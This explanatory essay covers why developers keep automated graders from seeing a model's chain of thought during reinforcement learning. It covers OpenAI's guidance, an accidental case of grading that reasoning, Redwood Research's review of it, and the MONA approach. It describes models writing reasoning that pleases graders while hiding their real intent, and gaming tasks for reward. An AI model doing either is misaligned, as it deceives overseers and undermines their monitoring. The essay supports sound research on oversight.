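A language model's *chain of thought* is the step-by-step reasoning it writes before it acts. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines for reinforcement learning, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, advise developers to keep automated graders from seeing this reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. Under this advice, an overseer who rewards sensible actions would not also reward sensible-looking reasoning.

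A model that earns reward for how its reasoning looks may learn to write what the grader likes instead of what led to its decision. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) points out that a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out.

OpenAI accidentally let graders read the chain of thought during some of the training of its recent models, and then investigated whether this had made the models harder to monitor. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, assessed the evidence that it had not and mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. This does not show that the practice is safe for later models, which may learn more from the same kind of reward.

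Like Sutton and Barto's maxim, OpenAI's policy leaves the model free to find its own way of thinking, but the policy's purpose is to keep the reasoning useful as evidence. The drawback is that during training, a grader that can't see the reasoning will reward a model for gaming a task if the model's actions look normal, even when its reasoning reveals the gaming. Developers who notice the gaming through monitoring can repair the task or remove it from the training data instead of penalizing the model for what it wrote.

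MONA requires the overseer to approve the agent's actions, but not to grade the reasoning behind them. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the agent could explain an action before the overseer judges it, but they warn that this can make gaming within a single step more likely, since a persuasive explanation can win approval for a bad action. A developer could let the overseer read that explanation but leave the chain of thought ungraded, so that a separate monitor could check whether the two agree.
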